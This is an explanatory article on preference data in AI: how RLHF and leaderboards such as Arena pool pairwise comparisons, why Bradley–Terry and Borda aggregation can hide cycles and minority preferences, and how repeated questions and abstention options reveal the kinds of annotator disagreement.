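# Whose preferences language models express, and what aggregated preference data hide

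## Preference data and the question of whose preferences they show

Preference data are records of choices between alternatives. In artificial intelligence, the basic unit is the pairwise comparison, a judgment that one of two items is preferable to the other. Developers of large language models collect these judgments from people to train and rank their systems. Researchers also ask the models themselves to make such comparisons and treat the pattern in the answers as the models' preferences. Both groups usually pool all the comparisons into a single aggregate ranking, regardless of which people or models made them.

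### Comparisons that people make between AI answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. (An annotator is anyone whose comparisons are used to train or rank AI models.) They fit a reward model to these records, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like that answer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Comparisons are useful because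 most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

One comparison in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. The reward model receives the question, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the reason for the choice. The participant may have cared about accuracy, liked the caution, or simply wanted a longer reply.

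Public leaderboards also use human comparisons to rank AI models. The best-known, Arena, began as a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and had collected more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the names. Anyone may vote, but according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. The leaderboard gives each model a rank, a score with a margin of error, and the range of ranks that the margin allows. In a worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes released in July 2025, the second- and third-placed models score 1,098 and 1,093 points, each with a margin of about 15 points either way, so those votes do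 not show which of the two models people prefer.

Training and ranking can draw on the same votes. Arena tells voters in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them improve their models, so a vote can count in the ranking and later influence a model that appears in it.

### Choices that models make

In the other kind of data, a language model makes the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, a comparison that allows no tie or abstention. Arena's votes are not forced in this way. When the platform was called LMArena, it told voters that they might find two answers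 tied, or both below standard.

Forcing a choice yields an answer for every pair, even when the chooser has no preference between the two items. The answer then depends on something else, such as which option came first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore swap the order of the options, ask repeatedly and pool the counts to get a probability for each pair instead of a single answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) varied the prompts further in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used four tasks with 50 items each, or 1,225 pairs per task. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with randomly drawn letters as labels. The models had to choose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The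 last two tasks have correct answers, so "preference" in this literature sometimes covers judgments of fact.

Instead of sampling repeatedly, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability of each option directly from the model's internal output at the start of its answer. This avoids sampling error, but it captures the choice before the model has written out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

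### What a ranking requires

A preference relation specifies which item in a pair a chooser prefers. The notation A ≻ B means that the chooser prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that the chooser is indifferent between them. Two conditions turn such a relation into a ranking. Completeness requires that, for every pair, the chooser either prefers one item or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold for a finite set of items, we can give each item a number so that the preferred item in any pair has the higher number.

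Without transitivity, no such numbers exist. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must choose among three military targets of equal value. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might give a sensible reason for each judgment. Yet no scale of wrongness fits all three, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

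Philosophers have long argued over whether a cycle of this kind is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts the classic argument that it is, in which a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents for each of a series of swaps and ends up with the original stamp and less money. It also describes a cycle that arises from ordinary tastes. Someone compares three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. They choose between boxes 1 and 2 by the red ball, between 2 and 3 by the green ball, and between 3 and 1 by the blue ball, and their preferences form a loop. A cycle can therefore have a structure behind it rather than come from random answering. Pooling the preferences of several choosers, each with a consistent ranking, can also produce a cycle.

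### Scores, win rates and rankings

People and models do not always repeat their answers, so the standard methods work with probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each item i a single score θᵢ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference in scores:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 1.1 gives the stronger item a 75% chance of winning. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, and comparisons can't determine the zero point. Arena's scores resemble chess ratings only because Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000, which doesn't change the predictions either.

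A reward model applies the same formula to answers. It gives each answer to a prompt a score, and training adjusts these scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization is a newer method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Mazeika and colleagues use the related Thurstonian model, in which an item's value varies between comparisons, following a bell curve.

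Suppose three items, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, and A beats C 90 times, which gives odds of 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Since 3 × 3 is 9, the model fits these results exactly, with scores of 2.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C.

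A simpler summary is the Borda count, an item's average chance of beating the alternatives. It is (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825 for A, (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5 for B, and (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175 for C. The order is A, B, C, as before.

If A instead beats C only 40 times in 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the majority verdicts form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda counts move closer together but keep their order. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, about 0.2, 0 and −0.2, give the same order.

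| | Consistent data | Cyclic data | Bradley–Terry fit to the cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| B beats C | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| A beats C | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Borda count of A | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Borda count of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Borda count of C | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The fitted model reproduces every Borda count but gets the comparison of A with C backwards. A reader with only the ranking could not tell whether it came from the consistent data or the cyclic data.

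Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For n items without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. If one ranking is A, B, C and another is B, A, C, the differences are 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and values near 0 mean that position in one list says almost nothing about position in the other. Three items allow only four possible values, so the measure becomes useful with longer lists, such as the 50 items that Chawla and colleagues rank. It also compares positions and nothing else. The consistent and the cyclic data in the table yield the same ranking, and so a correlation of 1, although most choices between A and C go to A in one and to C in the other.

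### What "preference" means when the chooser is a model

A preference, in the ordinary sense, is a mental state in which someone evaluates one thing relative to another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but his definition is useful for language models because researchers can observe their choices. Chawla and colleagues adopt a version of it. When they attribute preferences to a model, they mean that its behavior looks "as if" preference orderings had generated it, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Saying that a model prefers A to B then means that it chooses A more often than B when asked in a particular way, and implies nothing about inner experience.

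Mazeika and colleagues go further, treating sufficiently coherent choices as evidence that a model has values in a meaningful sense. That is a hypothesis about what explains the choices, and it needs evidence beyond the choices themselves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, argue that a set of choices can establish how a model ranks outcomes without establishing that it works harder for those near the top.

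### Three questions in "whose preferences"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model. It mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and it has a section on the model's own preferences among tasks. Someone who asks whose preferences such a model expresses could mean the workers' or the model's own.

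One question is whose judgments went into the model. Possible sources include hired annotators, leaderboard voters, the millions of people who wrote the text on which it first trained, and other AI systems. Liu and colleagues describe a method in which an AI evaluator picks the better answer in place of an annotator, and another, common in mathematics and programming, in which an automatic check of correctness replaces preference. Only the developer's records can settle whose judgments were used, and even a full list of annotators would leave part of the question open. The standard formula for a reward model has no term for the person who made the comparison. It assumes that all annotators share one set of underlying scores, so it cannot represent preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in what they prefer. If annotators do differ, someone has to decide whether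 the model should estimate the average, the view of a subgroup, or each person's own preferences.

To find out whose views a model's outputs resemble, researchers need comparable data from the people concerned, ideally their choices on the same items. Knowing where the model's preferences came from is not enough. A company could hire all its annotators in one country and still produce a model whose answers are closer to opinion in another, because the original training text shifted its answers that way or because the annotators were unlike their compatriots. A close match is also poor evidence of origin, since two groups can reach similar rankings without any contact.

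Both questions assume that the model has one set of preferences to trace or to match. Wasson and colleagues turn this assumption into a test with three versions. In the weakest, the model must follow a single order at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version raises the threshold to nine times in ten. The third tests whether the choices could come from several transitive orders, with the model using one or another each time it answers, an idea that mixture models develop further. A model might fail all three. The result affects what it means to say that a model's preferences resemble a population's. If a model's ranking changes when the options trade places, there are at least two rankings to compare with the population's, and a correlation based on their average may describe neither.

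## What is lost when different preferences are pooled

Pooling comparisons from several people can produce a pattern that none of them shows individually. This is clearest when each person's own choices are consistent.

### Three consistent voters, one inconsistent group

Suppose three voters rank three answers, A, B and C:

- Voter 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Voter 2: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Voter 3: C ≻ A ≻ B

Suppose three voters rank three options from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785. Each voter's preferences are transitive but the group's are not, so no set of scores for A, B, and C can reproduce the majority preferences.

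The standard methods still assign scores to the three answers. Each answer beats one rival in two-thirds of comparisons and loses to the other in two-thirds, so all three have a Borda count of 0.5, and their best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. Someone who saw only the scores would think the group was indifferent between the answers, although every voter has a preference in every pair.

A single score can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose that three of five voters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the other two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. But A's Borda count is 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, because every voter puts B first or second. Borda tends to favour consensus options and smooth over sharp disagreement, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

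How often cycles occur depends on the population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof, by a different Liu and colleagues (2025), that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows. That can't hold without further assumptions, because annotators who all agree never produce a cycle, and if annotators rank three answers at random, the chance levels off near 9% as more annotators are added.

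### Pooling people who answer with some randomness

We can instead have the three voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that their answers vary from one comparison to the next. Each voter gives a score of 6 to their first choice, 3 to their second and 0 to their third. Voters 1 and 3 now each pick A over B about 95% of the time, and voter 2 almost never does. When we pool their answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 64% of comparisons. The cycle remains even though each voter fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

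Most mixtures fail less dramatically. Here are two choosers who supply equal numbers of comparisons:

| | First chooser | Second chooser | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B beats C | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A beats C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each chooser's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply, since 9 × 1 and 1 × 9 both give 9. The pooled data break this rule, because their odds of 7 to 3 for each of the first two pairs imply odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%, for the third, while the true figure is 90%. Pooling averages the choosers' probabilities, and the averages generally don't follow the rule.

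Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single set of scores can't always reproduce the pooled choices of people with different preferences. In their example, two choosers give three answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. If a single set of scores fit their pooled choices, the results for the first and second answers and for the second and third would imply that the third beats the first 91.9% of the time. It actually does so 91.7% of the time, so the misfit is tiny. Some mixtures fit perfectly. Two people with exactly opposite scores produce 50% on every pair, just as one indifferent person would, so a good fit is no evidence that annotators agree.

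### What preference training computes

When annotators do not share one set of scores, a reward model trained in the standard way on their pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts in those comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to direct preference optimization, and to data in which some answers appear more often than others.

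The reason is fairly simple. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the current scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, this process stops when, for every answer y,

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

Here r is the fitted score, y′ is a rival drawn at random from the answers in the data, and σ(t) is the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a score lead of t. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must receive a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity to the mathematician Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry found it independently.

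If everyone shares the same rewards, ranking answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings also match when people's rewards differ, as long as the differences are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each one. The rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. Some students would benefit from an answer that mentions the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of annotators prefer a different answer, the one that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons, however much it would help the other students. It should rank higher by average utility, because it helps a few students a lot and only slightly inconveniences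 the rest.

If people always choose the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across their individual rankings. The count reflects that a student ranks the grant information first, but not how much more the student values it than the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not consider this purely a defect, because a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

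Borda counts also give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the five-voter example, the three people who favour A can make A win by claiming to rank B last, which lowers B's Borda count from 0.7 to 0.4, below A's 0.6. Annotators who understand how a company uses their comparisons have the same incentive.

### Compromise answers and outvoted minorities

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the gap between Borda count and average reward with summaries of different lengths. Three equally common types of user give them these rewards:

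| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward. Types A and C prefer medium to short by one point, so each picks medium with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Type B prefers short by three points and picks medium with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. On average, medium beats short with probability (0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731) / 3 = 0.503. By symmetry, medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, while short and long split their comparisons evenly. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, although the only people who rank it first prefer it by just one point.

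The fitted scores, about 0.013 for medium and 0 for the other two, reproduce all three percentages exactly. A single annotator with almost no opinion about length would produce the same data.

How far this changes the trained model depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model writes each length equally often and λ = 1, a model trained on average reward would write short and long summaries 36.8% of the time each, and medium ones 26.4%. Standard training would give 33.2%, 33.2% and 33.6%, so it mostly fails to teach the model what types A and B want. As the penalty weakens, the model produced by standard training writes medium summaries more and more often.

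Pooling does not always favour the middle. In another of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer one answer to a second, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, while the remaining 10% find the first answer offensive and give it −10 and the second 0.5. The first answer has an average reward of −0.1, but it wins 56% of comparisons and so ranks higher. Both examples depend on the way choice probabilities level off as reward gaps grow. A gap of 3 already produces the same choice 95% of the time, and a gap of 10 raises that only to just under 100%, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

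Disagreement can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each part and on the combined data, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy, while the combined model reached 68.2%. The combined model was therefore usable for both purposes, but it gave much less protection against jailbreaks than the harmlessness model.

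Averaging test results can hide a similar loss. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small language model on each of two preference datasets and measured how much more probable it made the answers that annotators had preferred. This margin varied widely with the annotators' education. It tended to be below the overall average for groups with few members, and these groups have little effect on that average. But each dataset's test set had only 425 comparisons, so the figures for the smallest groups are uncertain.

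### The choice of comparisons changes the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which rivals it faces. That makes the outcome of preference training depend on how the developer collected the data, even when the data are unlimited. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
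| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward and beats answer 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. But answer 1 beats answer 3 57.5% of the time, while answer 2 does so only 52.0% of the time, so including answer 3 more often favours answer 1 in the Borda count. If answers 1 and 2 appear equally often, answer 2 has the higher Borda count until answer 3 makes up about 3.7% of the sampled answers. Above that share, answer 1 has the higher count, even though nobody's preferences have changed and answer 3 is nobody's favourite. Noisier choices can also reverse the order. When all three answers appear equally often, answer 1 ranks above answer 2, but halving every reward difference in the choice formula puts answer 2 above answer 1.

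To test whether this happens with real opinions, the researchers used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who chose neither party or refused to say (7%). They estimated each group's rewards from how often its members chose each option, then calculated the comparisons those rewards would produce.

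When all options were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Republicans ranked it first and the unaffiliated group ranked it second. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the Borda winner.

This is a calculation based on survey data, and nobody in the survey compared options in pairs. The researchers also picked this question to illustrate a discrepancy. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases, or 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. For most questions the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward, possibly because the political groups gave similar answers. People within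 each party also disagree, and grouping by party still pools their preferences.

### How much welfare pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much users can lose. In its model, each user assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The higher β is, the more reliably choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means users may get half the achievable average utility.

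They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited users. If a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which a minority strongly prefers one answer and the majority mildly prefers all the others. With β = 4.6, 18.7% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. These preferences cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. But A has an average utility of 0.187 and the others only 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. Nothing in the comparisons distinguishes A, so when there are many answers, any method will probably fail to pick it. The ratio gets closer to 2.34 as the majority's preference weakens and the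 minority shrinks to keep the split even.

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Must stay close to a starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, without reducing the comparisons to scores. For the three-voter cycle, this means giving each answer a third of the time. The method achieves the best guarantee possible in this setting. For RLHF without a constraint, the upper limit at β = 4.6 is about 5.5.

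RLHF can do much worse when the model must stay close to its starting point. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and most comparisons involve C, a popular answer that the starting model almost never writes. The fitted scores for A and B then mainly reflect how each does against C. A tiny minority that loves B can lift B's score above A's, even if the majority gets some value from A and none from B. Since the constraint keeps the model from writing C often, training mainly shifts the model between A and B, and it shifts the model toward B.

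The same analysis applies to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores, such as Arena. In the worst case and for large β, another model could give users about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues find that the loss may be unlimited if the site does not draw the two models in a pair independently. This concerns them because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. These results describe the worst case over hypothetical populations and do not show that Arena's current leader is a poor choice.

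In practice the losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text and trained reward models on their pooled choices. The models ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

### The case for pooling

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type prefers a different answer, getting a utility of 1 from it and 0 from the other. Any single policy used for everyone gives an average utility of 0.5, however well the developer aggregates preferences, while a policy that chooses the answer by user type gives 1.

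The researchers tested the idea by using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion, where lower is better, in six overlapping groups, such as people who work from home. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone, 1.08 under a method that took group membership into account, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. On average, then, learning a single policy from the whole population's comparisons served the worst-off group less well than choosing coffees at random.

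But a developer may not know which group a user belongs to, and Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. A single model then needs a compromise, and Borda count is a defensible one because it favours answers that most people find acceptable. It can also agree with majorities in some circumstances. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, though the "majority" on a pair of answers may then be just one person.

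Shirali and colleagues argue for a different compromise, the average reward. They reason that because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, adding 5 to all of one person's rewards should not change the target. Suppose type A gives answers X and Y rewards of 3 and 0, and type B gives them 1 and 2. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off type picks X, since the lower reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y. Adding 5 to both of type A's rewards makes the lower rewards 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule switches to Y. The average favours X by one point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, always passes this test.

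The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every type of user has a reward function, and the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference in rewards.
- Rewards have no common zero point. If they did, as in the 0-to-1 scale that Gölz and colleagues use, adding 5 to one person's rewards would no longer be harmless, and the objection to helping the worst-off would fail.
- The combined score of an answer depends only on people's rewards for that answer. Borda count passes the test without being a weighted sum because it also uses the rewards of the alternatives.
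- The possible rewards cover a continuous range, and the combined score responds to them smoothly or at least monotonically.

The scale of each person's rewards also affects the average. The model assigns larger reward differences to people who choose more consistently, which gives them more influence. If they are consistent because they read carefully and not because they care more, they get too much weight. The proof does not establish what the weights should be. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people and that the choice is social as well as technical.

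Even a developer who chose equal weights could not calculate the average from anonymous single comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long annotators take to choose, as a clue to how strongly they feel, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same person. Shirali and colleagues add that even a model trained on a correctly estimated average should not be used to represent what a population collectively prefers. They regard such a model as a decision-making tool, which need not reflect people's underlying values.

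## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about disagreement

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare answers A and B once. The form allows no ties or abstentions, and exactly 500 people choose A. Three very different populations could produce this split:

- Everyone is undecided. Each annotator picks an answer, but would be just as likely to pick the other one next time.
- There are two firm camps. Half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B.
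- Everyone would rather abstain. The annotators see nothing to choose between the answers, and pick at random because the form requires a choice.

A developer should respond differently to disagreement depending on its cause. If everyone is undecided, the disagreement is noise, and the developer can average it out. If people are split into two firm camps, the developer has a reason to give different people different answers. If everyone would rather abstain, the developer needs to ask a better question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which kinds of data can distinguish these cases.

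### Direction, persistence and abstention

Their model gives each response a value: +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or a feeling that the answers can't be compared. An annotator's leaning is the average value of the responses they would give if they faced the same question many times. Someone who would choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has a leaning of 0.8. Three quantities then describe the population's view of a question:

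- **μ, the average direction**, is the mean leaning across annotators.
- **τ, persistent disagreement**, is the variance of the leanings across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same leaning and 1 if two equal camps always choose opposite answers.
- **α, the non-binary share**, is the proportion of responses that would be 0 if the form allowed it.

Under the model, people with no answer pick A or B with equal probability when the form forces a choice. A randomly drawn annotator therefore chooses A with probability (1 + μ)/2. If answers from the same person cannot be linked, forced choices determine μ but not τ or α.

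| | μ | τ | α | Choose A when forced | Change their answer when asked again | Abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone would rather abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A lopsided result limits the possible combinations of α and τ but still leaves many. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the combinations consistent with a given μ are exactly those with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if 70% of annotators choose A, μ is 0.4. It could be that 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B, in which case τ is 0.84 and α is 0. Every annotator might instead choose A 70% of the time, in which case τ and α are both 0. Or 40% might firmly prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly, in which case τ is 0.24 and α is 0.6.

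More answers of the same kind would not help, because these populations produce statistically identical data at any sample size. For any test used to distinguish two of them, the error rate on one plus the error rate on the other is 100%. For example, if a test always gives the result "firm camps" when the camps exist, it will also always give that result when everyone is undecided.

The assumption that people without a preference choose evenly may not hold, since they might favour the longer answer or the one on the left. In that case even μ is uncertain. Suppose 40% of annotators firmly prefer B, and the other 60% have no preference but all pick A because it comes first. A wins 60% to 40%, although everyone with a preference prefers B.

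### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Suppose a developer asks some annotators the same question twice and compares two rates: how often two different annotators disagree, and how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between annotators) − (disagreement within one annotator) = τ/2

If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the disagreement rate is (1 − average product)/2. For two different annotators, the average product is μ². For two answers from one annotator, it is the square of that person's leaning, which averages μ² + τ over the population. The disagreement rate is therefore τ/2 higher between two annotators than between two answers from one annotator.

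For example, suppose half the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Their leanings are 0.8 and −0.8, so μ is 0 and τ is 0.64. Two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability 0.50. One annotator asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The difference between these probabilities is 0.32, and doubling it gives τ, 0.64.

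A τ of 0.64 does not show how many people hold a firm view. If 32% of annotators always chose A, 32% always chose B and 36% picked at random, both rates would be the same as before. More than a third of this population has no leaning, whereas everybody in the earlier one has a strong but imperfect leaning. Asking each person four times would reveal only a small difference between the two. All four answers would match for 65.6% of people in the earlier population and 68.5% in this one. Even then, the data would not show whether the people who pick at random would rather have abstained.

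The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their leaning is taken into account. Memory can violate this assumption. Suppose everyone is undecided, but 60% of annotators remember and repeat their first answer. The other 40% answer afresh, and half of them give a different answer, so only 20% of people contradict themselves. Two different people still disagree 50% of the time. The gap of 30 percentage points implies a τ of 0.6, although the true value is 0.

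Stable habits also count as persistent disagreement. If the form always shows A on the left, someone who always clicks left appears to have a firm preference for A. Randomising the order each time turns this habit into noise. Other stable differences, such as two annotators reading the instructions differently, are harder to remove. Saravanan and colleagues accept that τ covers all of these and does not show which reflect people's values.

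Estimating τ precisely also takes many labels per question. If 64 people each answer the question in the 90–10 example twice, and the developer already knows μ from many single answers, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.64 from 0, but a dataset with only one or two labels for each pair of answers can't provide even that precision for individual questions.

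### Letting people abstain

If people can abstain, researchers can measure α directly as the share who do. They can also measure μ as the share who choose A minus the share who choose B, without assuming anything about how people choose when they have no preference. In the case where A won by 60% to 40%, 60% would abstain, 40% would choose B and nobody would choose A.

Abstention does not reveal τ, because if nobody abstains and the answers split evenly, the annotators could be either undecided or in two firm camps. To determine all three quantities, a developer needs both to repeat questions and to let annotators abstain.

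A single button for "no preference" also combines different reasons for not choosing. Two answers may be equally good, or each may be better in a way that the annotator can't weigh against the other. Separate buttons would distinguish these cases, much as Arena let voters distinguish a tie from two poor answers. With either design, abstentions may not match a lack of preference, because some people may abstain to save effort and others may avoid abstaining to look diligent.

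If annotators answer twice and can abstain each time, the developer can also learn whether some people consistently abstain more than others, and whether those people lean towards one answer when they do choose.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the approach on three kinds of simulated question: one with little persistent disagreement or abstention, one with high persistent disagreement (τ = 0.35), and one with high abstention (α = 0.35). The questions had matching values of μ, so their anonymous choices looked alike. For each question, a rule chose whether to average out the noise, personalise, or ask for more feedback. With anonymous choices alone, it did little better than chance. Adding repeated answers let it recognise persistent disagreement but not hidden abstention, and the reverse was true when abstentions were added instead. It reliably chose the right action for all three kinds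 of question only when it had both.

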